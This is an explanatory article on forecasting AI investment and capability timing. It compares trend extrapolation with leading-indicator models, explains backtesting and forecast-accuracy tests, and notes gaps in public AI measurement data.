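# Forecasting AI investment and capability timing: leading indicators compared with trend extrapolation

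## Two ways to forecast AI spending and AI abilities

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) use current data to estimate how much companies will spend on AI, or what AI systems will be able to do, at a later date. Forecasters mostly use one of two methods. Some extrapolate the past trend in whatever they want to predict. If spending on data centres has grown by half each year, they assume that it will grow by half again. Others use a leading indicator, a different series that moves first. For example, they might infer future spending from current orders for chips. A well-known early example of extrapolation is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The use of leading indicators comes from the study of business cycles, where Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns did the pioneering work in 1938.

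A forecast's origin is the date it is made from, and the forecast can use only data available by then. Its horizon is the time between the origin and the date being forecast. A forecast made in December 2026 for December 2029 has a horizon of three years. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a "time horizon" that refers to the length of a task rather than to calendar time.

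### What forecasters try to predict

Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for the research organisation RAND, puts AI infrastructure spending by companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than 300 billion dollars a year. Forecasters also predict computing capacity. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a frontier model, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to the same review. Neither capex nor training compute has an upper limit by definition, and both grow by percentages, so forecasters usually work with their logarithms.

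A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its score cannot pass 100%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the best scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, which left little room for further growth. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

The last kind of target is a date, such as the day AI can do all the programming at an AI company. Such a milestone happens only once, so it has no past values to extrapolate. The forecaster has to pick a series to extend and decide what value would mean the milestone has been reached. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the trend. If the series doubles every seven months, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or almost two years.

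### Trend models

A trend model uses only the past values of the series itself. The simplest useful one is the random walk with drift in logarithms. With $y_t$ for the logarithm of the series in period $t$, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, meaning the average growth per period, and $n_t$ is a random shock. The forecast for $\tau$ periods ahead is $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$, with $\hat\mu$ as the estimate of the drift. Without logarithms this is ordinary compound growth: take the last value and multiply it by average past growth, once for each period. A series that stands at 100 and has grown by 30% a year gets forecasts of 130, 169 and 220.

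The obvious way to estimate the drift is to subtract the first logarithm from the last and divide by the number of steps between them. The values in between cancel out, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting point, as Nau (2014) warns in *Notes on the random walk model*. The S&P 500 share index grew about 6.9% a year from 1950 to 2009, but much faster in the 1950s and much slower in the 1970s. Estimates from AI data have the same problem. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace at the end. Sarma and colleagues note that AI agents would reach week-long projects in the late 2020s at the slower rate, and as early as late 2026 at the faster one.

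Shocks in a random walk accumulate, so the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon. A four-year forecast has twice the typical error of a one-year forecast. This rule holds only if the drift, or average growth rate, is known and constant. If the drift changes, errors grow faster.

Three variants recur in work on AI:

- The exponential trend fits one straight line through all the logarithms, $y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$. After an unusually bad year its forecast jumps back to the line, whereas the random walk carries on from the latest value. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.
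- The logistic trend follows an S-shaped curve. Growth looks exponential far below the ceiling, is close to linear around the midpoint (the inflection point), and then fades.
- The broken trend has one growth rate up to some date and another afterwards. Such a date is a structural break.

The same few data points can support more than one of these shapes. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, a series that METR had described as exponential. Their curve's inflection point, 6 June 2025, had already passed, and its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This gap partly reflects different fitting methods. They minimised errors in the time horizon itself, where the few largest values dominate, while METR fitted logarithms, which weight a doubling equally at any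 size. Ge, Bastani and Bastani say that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

### Adding a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a series whose movements should come before those of the quantity being forecast. A leading-indicator model can be the trend model with one more term:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + \gamma\,\Delta x_{t-L} + n_t.$$

Here $\Delta x_{t-L}$ is the indicator's growth $L$ periods earlier, $L$ is the lead time, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the target responds. If $\gamma$ is zero, the equation reduces to the trend model. Even an indicator that is related to the target can make forecasts worse, because the forecaster has to estimate $\gamma$ from limited data and may get it wrong.

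A more general version includes several lags at once, and each lag adds a coefficient to estimate. *Lagged predictors*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, models an insurance company's monthly requests for quotations as depending on its television advertising. Of four candidate models fitted to 40 months of data, the one using only the current and previous month's advertising scores best on a criterion that penalises extra coefficients. Forecasters of yearly AI spending have fewer than 40 observations to work with.

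A forecaster first has to decide what to predict. *Leading Indicators* (Marcellino, 2005), a survey of the economic literature, contrasts two American indexes. The Conference Board's is designed to anticipate turning points in the level of economic activity, while James Stock and Mark Watson's is designed to predict growth over the next six months. A series may predict one well and the other badly. For example, falling share prices might signal that AI spending is about to fall without indicating how far.

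### Lead time and conditional forecasts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that capital spending grows each year by the same percentage that chip orders grew the year before. Both normally grow by 30% a year, but in 2026 orders grew by 60% and spending was 100. At the end of 2026, a forecaster can predict with some confidence that spending will be 160 in 2027, because companies have already ordered the chips.

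Spending in 2028 depends on orders in 2027, and spending in 2029 on orders in 2028, neither of which are known yet. A three-year forecast with a one-year indicator therefore needs two years of forecast orders, which usually come from extrapolation. If order growth returns to its normal 30%, spending reaches 270 in 2029, compared with 220 from the trend model alone. If orders keep growing by 60%, spending reaches 410, and if they stay flat, it stays at 160. The indicator adds one year of observed orders, which raises the forecast for each later year by about a quarter, but the rest of the 2029 figure still depends on a trend forecast of orders.

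A forecaster can avoid this problem by making a conditional forecast, which takes the future value of the indicator as given. OTexts forecasts the insurance company's quotations for 20 months this way, assuming that advertising stays at 8 units a month. The calculation uses one observed advertising figure, in the first month, and the rest are assumed. This works for a manager who sets the advertising budget and wants to know how it will affect quotations. An outsider who wants to predict the number of quotations needs an unconditional forecast, which requires predicting advertising too.

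Statements about AI often mix conditional and unconditional forecasts. "If training compute grows fourfold a year, scores will reach 80% by 2028" is conditional. It can be right about the link between compute and scores even if the 2028 score is far from 80%, because compute may grow at a different rate. Formal accuracy tests also have to account for the unfair advantage an indicator model has over a trend model when it receives the indicator's true later values.

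### Which series might lead

Some candidate leading indicators are economic and others are technical. An indicator can also be a forecasting target, as when computing capacity is used to forecast AI abilities but is itself predicted in forecasts of spending and construction.

| Series | What it might lead | Rough lead, by judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server orders | Capital spending, computing capacity | A few months to a year |
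| Companies' own spending guidance | Capital spending | Up to about a year |
| AI companies' revenue | Capital spending | Uncertain, perhaps one to two years |
| Share prices and bond yields | Spending, milestone dates | No fixed lead |
| Data centres under construction | Computing capacity | One to two years |
| Training compute | Benchmark scores, time horizon | Months, from training to release |
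| Gains in algorithmic efficiency | Benchmark scores, time horizon | Months, and often secret |
| Other benchmarks | Benchmark scores, time horizon | Little or none |

Few of these leads reach two years, and the arithmetic of the chip example applies to all of them.

Capital spending can itself indicate future AI abilities, since it shows what well-informed companies are willing to bet on. Sarma and colleagues take this signal seriously but find it partly circular. The companies that spend the most are often the ones that predict advanced AI soonest, so their spending and their forecasts are not independent evidence. Companies could also invest just as much because they fear falling behind a rival, even if they have no confidence in the technology.

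### The case for simple trends

A trend model has few parts that can go wrong. The random walk with drift needs one growth rate and no forecast of any other series. Each forecast starts from the latest value, so a sudden jump in the level spoils one forecast but not later ones. Farmer and Lafond tested the model on the costs of 53 technologies by forecasting from past dates as if later costs were unknown. Trends in their data did break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting hopeless, and they did not need to know why any particular cost had risen or fallen.

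In the cases that the blogger Scott Alexander collects in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), people who overrode a trend on general grounds did poorly. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and the rates kept falling. Official forecasters made the same mistake with the growth of solar power. Alexander's main example is the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues. The next AI model released after their analysis exceeded the curve. Alexander selected these cases, so they cannot show how often predictions that a trend will flatten are right. They do show that knowing a limit exists does little to help forecasters predict when a trend will slow.

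For someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. In one simple version, the chance that a trend of age $T$ survives at least $t$ more years is $T/(T+t)$. Counting from 2019, rapid AI progress was seven years old in 2026, which gives an even chance of at least seven more years and a 22% chance of less than two. The rule assumes that the observer encounters the trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful when people start to study a trend because it has become spectacular. Alexander prefers to rely on an understanding of the process when one is available.

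### The case for looking beyond the trend

A trend model cannot predict a change in whatever drives the trend. Ge and colleagues describe how such a change could happen in AI. If overall ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve and maturing at a different time, then its logarithm is a sum that grows at a rate roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet matured. Growth slows as each one levels off and stops after the last, unless researchers find a new one. They date the inflection of basic language models to November 2024 and that of "reasoning" training, which teaches models to work through problems in steps, to June 2026. These dates are based on the same few models as their single curve and warrant the same caution. The mechanism doesn't depend on the dates, and someone who tracks only overall ability sees a smooth line for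 as long as new technologies arrive in time.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that extrapolators expect too little. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do had no entry for programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering. Nobody could have extrapolated progress in these areas because there was no trend yet. Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI already does with minimal competence. For tasks on which AI scores near zero, a straight line through the scores may put success decades away, but scores on past benchmarks have not risen in straight lines.

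Erdil's main economic example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu takes the 20% of American tasks (by wages) that language models could affect, keeps the 23% of those that would be worth automating, and applies a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil finds the estimate reasonable for a slightly better version of existing language models but far too low for what AI will be in ten years. This criticism doesn't apply to trend models, however, because Acemoglu's calculation contains no growth rate. It holds the list of tasks fixed, which is closer to assuming no change than to assuming steady change.

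Erdil's alternative is to reason from the human brain, with computation as the indicator. The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists, and evolution found it with at most about $10^{45}$ operations. AI researchers have used at most about $10^{30}$ so far, which leaves fifteen powers of ten between the two figures. If the computation they need to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall in any of these, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of them, giving a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to account for doubts about the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. This method gives an estimate where a trend gives none, but the estimate depends almost entirely on spreading the probability evenly over the fifteen powers of ten, an assumption that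 can't be checked against past data.

Economists can check how well ordinary indicators predicted in the past, but they have found past performance an unreliable guide. Stock and Watson's index gave heavy weight to financial series that had predicted the American economy very well in the 1980s but were of little use in the next two recessions. Marcellino calls such changes in which variables lead others "the biggest problem and challenge" for this kind of forecasting. An indicator model can therefore fail if the target's own growth changes or if its link to the indicator changes, while a trend model can fail only in the first way. Farmer and Lafond still thought data on production, patents or research spending would probably improve on their random walk model, which they offered as the benchmark to beat.

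## How to test whether an indicator improves a forecast

Forecasters usually compare an indicator model with a trend model by backtesting. They choose past dates, forecast with both models using only the data available then, and check which forecasts came closer to the outcomes. These forecasts have to be out-of-sample, meaning that neither model was fitted to the outcomes it forecasts. An indicator model that contains the trend model always fits past data at least as well, because it has an extra coefficient, so a better fit doesn't show that the indicator improves forecasts. Rossi (2013) warns in *Advances in Forecasting under Instability*, a survey of the economic evidence, that a good fit within the sample does not necessarily carry over to new data.

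### A backtest step by step

Take invented annual figures for capital spending from 2015 to 2025, and a horizon of three years.

1. Choose the forecast origins. If the models need five years of data, 2015 to 2019, the first origin is the end of 2019. The last is the end of 2022, three years before the data stop.
2. Fit both models at each origin, using only the data up to that date. An expanding window always starts in 2015 and gets longer. A rolling window drops its oldest year each time it takes in a new one, so it stays at five years.
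3. Forecast spending three years after each origin. The indicator model may use only the indicator values known at the origin, since later values would turn the exercise into a conditional forecast.
4. Subtract each forecast from the outcome, in logarithms if the series grows by percentages.
5. Square the errors, average them and take the square root. This gives each model's root mean squared error, or RMSE. Divide the indicator model's RMSE by the trend model's.

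Suppose the errors, in hundredths of a logarithm (roughly per cent), come out like this:

| Origin (end of year) | Year forecast | Trend model's error | Indicator model's error | Difference in squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2022 | 10 | 20 | −300 |
| 2020 | 2023 | 20 | 10 | 300 |
| 2021 | 2024 | 40 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 2022 | 2025 | 30 | 20 | 500 |

The trend model's RMSE is 27.4 and the indicator model's is 18.0, a ratio of 0.66. A ratio below 1 means the indicator model was more accurate by this measure. RMSE squares each error, which gives large misses a lot of weight, and more than half of the trend model's total squared error comes from 2024. Without that year, the ratio is 0.80.

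### Data as first published

Statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes years later, so a backtest needs the data as they stood at each forecast origin. *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) gives an example from the US government's index of leading indicators. In September 1974 the index was still rising steadily, although a recession had begun ten months earlier. The Commerce Department later changed how it built the index, and the December 1989 version predicts the same recession well. A backtest on that version would count a warning that forecasters did not have in 1973.

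Revisions can also change the value being forecast. The first estimate of American growth for early 1977 was an annual rate of 5.2%. Estimates published in 1981 and 1982 reached 9.6%, and later ones came down to 4.9%. Croushore explains that revisions like these affect a forecast by changing the numbers that go into the model, the coefficients that the forecaster estimates, and sometimes the choice of model.

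Switching from revised data to the data available at the time has reversed at least one well-known result. Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch found that the leading index greatly improved forecasts of American industrial production from 1968 to 1988 when they used revised data, but the benefit vanished when they used the data available at the time. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, repeated the test for 1989 to 2009 with the data available at the time, and the index did better. It cut the mean squared error by 10–15% at horizons of one to six months, equivalent to a 5–8% cut in RMSE. At 24 months, none of their methods significantly outperformed a model that used only the target's own past values.

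Tests that use AI data should also include only what was known at the forecast date. If researchers estimated in 2024 how much computation went into a 2022 model, a forecast as of 2022 can't use that estimate. It can't use scores from a benchmark that didn't exist yet, either.

Choosing the indicator in hindsight also lets later information into the test, though less obviously. In 2026, anyone looking for a leading indicator of AI spending knows that demand for AI chips has soared, but a forecaster in 2019 might have picked smartphone sales. Searching through many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose that eight indicators are all worthless, and that each beats the trend in half of all periods by luck. In a test with two separate periods, each has a 25% chance of beating the trend in both. If their luck is independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one will. A forecaster can guard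 against hindsight by backtesting the rule for choosing indicators, so that the forecast from each past date uses the indicator the rule would have picked then. It is safest to name the indicator publicly and wait for new data.

### Three tests for three questions

A lower RMSE may be luck. Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the trend model's squared error minus the indicator model's, as in the last column of the table, and let $\bar d$ be its average over $P$ forecasts. If the models are equally accurate, $\bar d$ should be close to zero. The test divides it by an estimate of its uncertainty:

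$$DM = \sqrt{P}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = c_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\tau-1} c_j.$$

Here $\tau$ is the horizon, $c_0$ is the variance of $d_t$, and $c_j$ is its covariance with its own value $j$ periods earlier. The formula includes the covariances because three-year forecasts made a year apart have two years in common, so their errors tend to move together. In large samples, if the models were equally good, a value beyond ±1.96 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

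With few forecasts the test raises too many false alarms. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, corrected it by replacing $\sqrt P$ with a smaller factor:

$$DM^* = \sqrt{P + 1 - 2\tau + \frac{\tau(\tau-1)}{P}}\;\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega}.$$

They also compare the result with Student's $t$ distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom, which sets a higher bar than the normal distribution.

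The Diebold–Mariano test suits two sets of forecasts from unrelated sources, such as a survey and a model. Here the models are usually nested, meaning that the indicator model becomes the trend model if the coefficient $\gamma$ on the indicator is zero. Clark and West (2006) point out in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* that the comparison favors the trend model when $\gamma$ is zero. The two models are then equivalent, but the indicator model still has to estimate $\gamma$, and the error in that estimate adds noise to its forecasts. The trend model should therefore be more accurate on average.

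Their remedy is to subtract the noise. For each forecast they calculate

$$f_t = (y_t - \hat y_{1t})^2 - \left[(y_t - \hat y_{2t})^2 - (\hat y_{1t} - \hat y_{2t})^2\right],$$

where $\hat y_{1t}$ is the trend model's forecast and $\hat y_{2t}$ the indicator model's. The last term, the squared gap between the two forecasts, measures the noise. If the average of $f_t$ is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, the indicator passes at the 5% level. In 48 sets of simulations with a worthless indicator, a test meant to give false alarms 10% of the time gave them about 8% of the time with the adjustment. Without it the figure was below 1%, so the unadjusted test would also miss many useful indicators. These were one-step forecasts. For longer horizons and small samples, Clark and West found that a bootstrap, which simulates the test's distribution by resampling, worked distinctly better.

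An indicator can pass the Clark–West test and still make forecasts worse. Suppose the trend model has a mean squared error of 750, the indicator model has 800, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 175. The adjusted difference is 750 − (800 − 175) = 125, in the indicator's favour. This would be evidence that the indicator contains information about the future, but a forecaster who used the model as estimated would have done better with the trend.

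For someone choosing a method to use next year, accuracy in practice matters more. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) therefore compares whole forecasting methods, including the estimation procedure and the length of the data window, so estimation noise counts against a method. The test is also conditional, meaning that it checks whether anything known at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better. The forecaster regresses $d_t$ on, for example, a constant and the latest known value of $d$. If these have predictive power, the fitted equation gives a rule for switching between methods. An indicator might beat the trend only when chip orders are growing unusually fast, and a comparison of averages could miss this. The test requires a data window of limited length, so it can't be used with an expanding window, and its theory assumes many forecasts.

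### Four errors from eleven years

With $T$ years of data, a first window of $m$ years and a horizon of $\tau$ years, the number of forecasts is $T - \tau - m + 1$. Eleven years of data, a five-year window and a three-year horizon give four forecasts. These are weaker evidence than four independent forecasts would be, because the periods they cover overlap. The periods are 2020–2022, 2021–2023, 2022–2024 and 2023–2025, and only the first and last have no year in common. A surprise in 2022 therefore affects three of the four errors.

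In the example, $\bar d$ is 425 and $\hat\omega$ is 165, so the uncorrected Diebold–Mariano statistic is 5.2. The small-sample correction reduces it to 1.8. With three degrees of freedom, it would have to exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level, so the one-third reduction in RMSE is not statistically significant.

Even this calculation nearly failed. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so with four forecasts at a three-year horizon, $\hat\omega^2$ reduces to minus half the product of the first and last deviations. If the first and last values of $d_t$ lie on the same side of the average, the estimated variance is negative, which is impossible for a true variance, and the statistic cannot be computed. This would have happened if the trend model had missed 2025 by 28 instead of 30. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance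 Estimates in Small Samples*, found that for forecasts six periods ahead, the estimated variance was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight.

They recommend a version of the test that estimates the variance differently, so the estimate can't be negative. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) introduces this version and shows that it keeps false alarms at the intended rate with a small number of forecasts. This version can't add any history, though, and neither can quarterly data, which would give more forecasts but no more separate three-year periods. A one-year horizon would give six errors with no overlap, but it would answer a different question.

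The first window, 2015 to 2019, also has too little data to fit the indicator model reliably. A common way to forecast three years ahead is to regress three-year growth on the indicator's value at the start of the period. The window contains only two complete three-year periods, 2015–2018 and 2016–2019, and a line with two coefficients passes exactly through any two points. The trend model needs only an average growth rate, which can be estimated from the four annual changes in the same window.

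### Two series that both rise

Almost everything connected with AI has grown since 2015, so almost any two series will look related. Suppose spending grows by 30% a year and an unrelated series grows by 20%, and each typically deviates from its trend by 10%, independently of the other. Over eleven years, the correlation between their logarithms will be about 0.98. Economists call this spurious regression. It can also occur between random walks with no drift, because each moves away from its starting point for long periods, and those periods can easily overlap. The usual significance tests assume independent errors, so they will give a significant result even though the series are unrelated.

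Forecasters can correct for this by removing the trend from both series and checking whether deviations in one predict later deviations in the other. For example, they can check whether spending grew faster than usual in the year after chip orders did. The indicator equation in the previous section already has this form, since it relates growth in one series to growth in the other and captures average growth in the drift $\mu$. Heij and colleagues also used growth rates. The alternative is to fit a straight line to each series and use the distances from it, but this is riskier because those distances can themselves wander if the series is a random walk. In a backtest, the forecaster also has to fit the line separately at each forecast origin, because a line fitted to all eleven years would give the 2019 forecast information about later spending.

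Removing the trend also removes most of the apparent evidence, and the growth rates that remain are noisier than levels. If orders and spending both grew by exactly 30% every year, their levels would be perfectly correlated, but with no deviations from the trend, the data could not show whether orders drive spending or both simply rise over time. Training compute has nearly this problem because it has risen along with release date, the rival predictor in a backtest on benchmark scores by Govind Pimpale and colleagues.

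### Structural breaks and the choice of window

A longer window averages out more noise but may include years when growth was different. Suppose growth changed three years ago after five years at the old rate, and annual growth varies randomly by about 15 percentage points around its true rate. An average over all eight years has a standard error of 5.3 points but is biased by five eighths of the shift. An average over the last three years has a standard error of 8.7 points and no bias. The shorter window is more accurate on average only if the shift was larger than about 11 points. If growth rose from 20% to 26%, a forecaster would do better to average all eight years.

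In practice, forecasters don't know when a break happened, or whether three fast years are a break or luck. Trying several windows and reporting the best one biases the test in the same way as trying several indicators. Showing the RMSE ratio for a range of windows is more honest. If the indicator improves the forecast with five years of data but worsens it with six, the result is fragile. Forecasters can also model the changes explicitly, for instance with coefficients that drift over time. Giacomini and Rossi (2015) find that this can help, depending on the method.

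Breaks also complicate the comparison between forecasts. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) points out that a break in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. A sudden rise in average growth can reduce the accuracy of a trend model and an indicator model in the same proportion, leaving their relative accuracy unchanged. An indicator that has barely moved for years adds little to a forecast until it starts to vary more, even if its relationship to the target stays the same. Rossi advises checking accuracy period by period instead of relying on one average. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares average accuracy over the whole sample, can lose power to detect a difference when the relative accuracy of the two forecasts varies over time.

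In *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (2003), Stock and Watson tested whether an indicator's success lasts, using up to 38 candidates, mostly asset prices, in seven countries between 1959 and 1999. Some predicted growth or inflation in some places and periods, but an indicator's past success was largely unrelated to its later success. So even a properly run backtest shows only that the indicator helped during the years tested.

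### Shrinkage, combination and pooling

With so little data, using an indicator fully and ignoring it are often both poor options. Leaving it out causes an error proportional to the true $\gamma$, while including it causes a typical error proportional to $s$, the standard error of the estimated $\gamma$. So including the indicator improves the forecast on average only if the true $\gamma$ is larger in magnitude than $s$.

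Shrinkage is a compromise. The forecaster multiplies the estimated coefficient by a number between zero and one, which pulls the forecast part of the way back to the trend. The multiplier that minimises the expected squared error is

$$k = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + s^2}.$$

If the true effect equals its standard error, $k$ is one half. Forecasters don't know the true $\gamma$, so they set $k$ from a prior judgment or from earlier data. Giacomini and White compared shrinkage with two other ways of handling 146 monthly American series, at horizons of up to a year. Shrinkage appeared to be the best method for measures of real activity, such as production. For price indexes, none of the three methods was distinguishable from a model using only the target's past. The method that selected individual predictors by significance tests performed poorly for most variables and often forecast less accurately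 than the simple benchmarks.

Forecasters can also average the two models' forecasts without changing either model. If the models have the same RMSE and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average has an RMSE $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times as large. With a correlation of 0.5, this is a reduction of 13%. In Stock and Watson's data, combining many unstable indicator forecasts apparently improved on trend models reliably, which the individual indicators did not. An indicator that forecasts worse than the trend on its own can therefore still deserve some weight in the average.

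When each series is short, a forecaster can pool evidence from several. Farmer and Lafond could test the random walk on short histories because they had 53 technologies. A forecaster could likewise estimate a single coefficient on training compute across 20 AI benchmarks. Pooling helps less when the series' errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ series provide only as much information as $N/(1 + (N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. High correlations are likely, since developers test the same few models on every benchmark and one strong release raises every score. Pooling also assumes that all the benchmarks respond to compute in the same way. Where they don't, the forecaster can shrink each benchmark's coefficient towards the common average.

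### Scoring a date that has not arrived

An AI milestone may not have been reached by the time someone wants to score a forecast of its date. Leaving out such forecasts would bias the comparison, because only those whose milestones came early would remain. A forecast that gives only a single date can still be partly scored. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, a forecast of 2025 is at least a year too early, but a forecast of 2029 could still turn out to be early, late or right.

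Probabilities allow a better score. Suppose one forecaster gave a 60% chance that the event would happen by the end of 2026, and another gave 10%. If it hasn't happened by then, each receives the logarithm of the probability they left for later dates, which is $\ln 0.4 = -0.92$ for the first and $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$ for the second, where higher is better. Now suppose the event happens in 2027, to which the first had given 30% and the second 5%. The scores become $\ln 0.3 = -1.20$ and $\ln 0.05 = -3.00$, so the first forecaster now scores higher. Until an event happens, whoever gave more probability to later dates scores higher, and someone who said "never" has a perfect score. An interim ranking can therefore show that a forecast was too early but not that it was too late. Even after the event, the score is based on a single observation.

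The revision test doesn't require waiting for the outcome. It uses successive forecasts of the same fixed target, such as spending in 2028. If each forecast makes full use of the available information, only news can change it, and news is by definition unpredictable. Today's revision should therefore not help to predict the next one. To check this, a forecaster fits

$$r_t = a + b\,r_{t-1} + u_t,$$

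where $r_t$ is the latest revision, $r_{t-1}$ the one before and $u_t$ the unexplained part. For an efficient forecast, both $a$ and $b$ are zero. If $b$ is positive, revisions tend to follow each other in the same direction, which suggests that the forecaster reacts to news too slowly. A consistently positive $a$ means that the forecasts start too low, a pattern to look for in analysts' revisions of their capital spending estimates.

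Testing whether revisions are predictable works better on the probability that an event happens by a fixed date than on its expected date. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year. The expected wait is ten years, and it's still ten years after a year without the event, so the expected date moves back by one year. Someone who looks only at events that haven't happened will therefore see predictable delays even from an efficient forecaster. They miss the 10% chance of the event happening in the coming year and bringing the date forward by nine years, which exactly balances the 90% chance of a one-year delay. Even with probabilities, passing the test shows that the forecaster uses information efficiently but is little evidence of accuracy, since someone who never changes a forecast has no revisions to predict.

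### Gaps in the public data on AI

All these methods require the indicator and the target to be measured for the same systems or dates, on scales that stay the same. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined whether public data on leading AI models meet these conditions. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the data would not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026.

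Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers let anyone download the trained model, have compute estimates, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon and only eight have a compute estimate. No closed system from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate. The gaps therefore reflect companies' decisions about what to disclose, and a forecaster can't treat them as random.

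Every AI system has a release date, so a calendar trend for METR's time horizon can use 26 systems in Costa's sample, while a forecast based on training compute can use only seven. This gives the calendar trend an advantage unrelated to accuracy. A fair comparison would score both on the same seven systems, but their release dates are clustered, and the sample was not designed to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or data.

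The measurements also come from few places. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's time horizon programme. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally, although 16 sources contributed. METR's measurements share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all 52 results, and nobody else runs a comparable long-term series to check them against. Costa does not fault METR for this concentration and credits its documentation with making the audit possible.

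Finally, benchmarks can change between versions. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon measure with version 1.1, and seven systems have results on both. Costa estimates that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If the new version had multiplied every time horizon by the same factor, the figure would be 1. At the central estimate, a doubling time of seven months on the old scale becomes 5.8 months on the new one (5.0 to 6.9 across the confidence interval) with no change in the AI systems. A forecaster who joined the two versions without adjustment could mistake the change of scale for a structural break.

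Six systems have scores on both MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point gain on MMLU goes with a 1.31-point gain on MMLU-Pro. On the logit scale, which takes the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer and so stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the slope is 0.98, close to the slope of 1 expected from a simple shift in difficulty. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and demands more reasoning, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test of the method, not as a true conversion between scores.

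With six or seven systems in common, either link could reliably reveal only distortions of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would require about 31 systems measured on both versions for METR and about 23 for the MMLU pair. These estimates assume that the extra systems are as noisy and as widely spread as the existing ones. The sample includes only some AI releases, and developers may have much fuller private records. To help outsiders, Costa recommends publishing the exact benchmark version, the computing budget and tools given to the model, and the systems that connect the indicator to the target. Forecasters should also fix the backtest's rules in advance and check whether their stated ranges still contain the outcomes after the measuring method changes.

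## Business investment and the electronics cycle: what economists' forecast contests found

Economists have decades of quarterly figures on American business investment, or what companies spend on buildings, machinery and other lasting equipment. With that much data, they can test whether indicators predict investment better than its own past values do, using dozens of forecasts instead of four.

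### Three models of investment

The traditional models each link investment to something that should move before it. Richard Kopcke, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, set them out in a 1993 article. In his notation, $I_t$ is real investment in period $t$, $K$ is the stock of capital, and $a$, $b_i$ and $c$ are coefficients the forecaster estimates. The sums run over recent periods.

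- The accelerator model assumes that firms need capital in proportion to their output $Q$, so they invest when output outgrows the capital they already have: $I_t = a + \sum_i b_i Q_{t-i} + cK_{t-1}$.
- The Tobin's q model, named after the economist James Tobin, uses the ratio $q$ of companies' market value to the cost of replacing their assets. If $q$ is above 1, a dollar of new capital should add more than a dollar of market value, so firms have a reason to invest. The output terms give way to $\sum_i b_i (q-1)_{t-i}K_{t-i-1}$.
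- The cash-flow model assumes that firms invest more readily when they can pay with their own money. It uses $\sum_i b_i (F/C)_{t-i}$, where $F$ is cash flow and $C$ is the price of capital goods.

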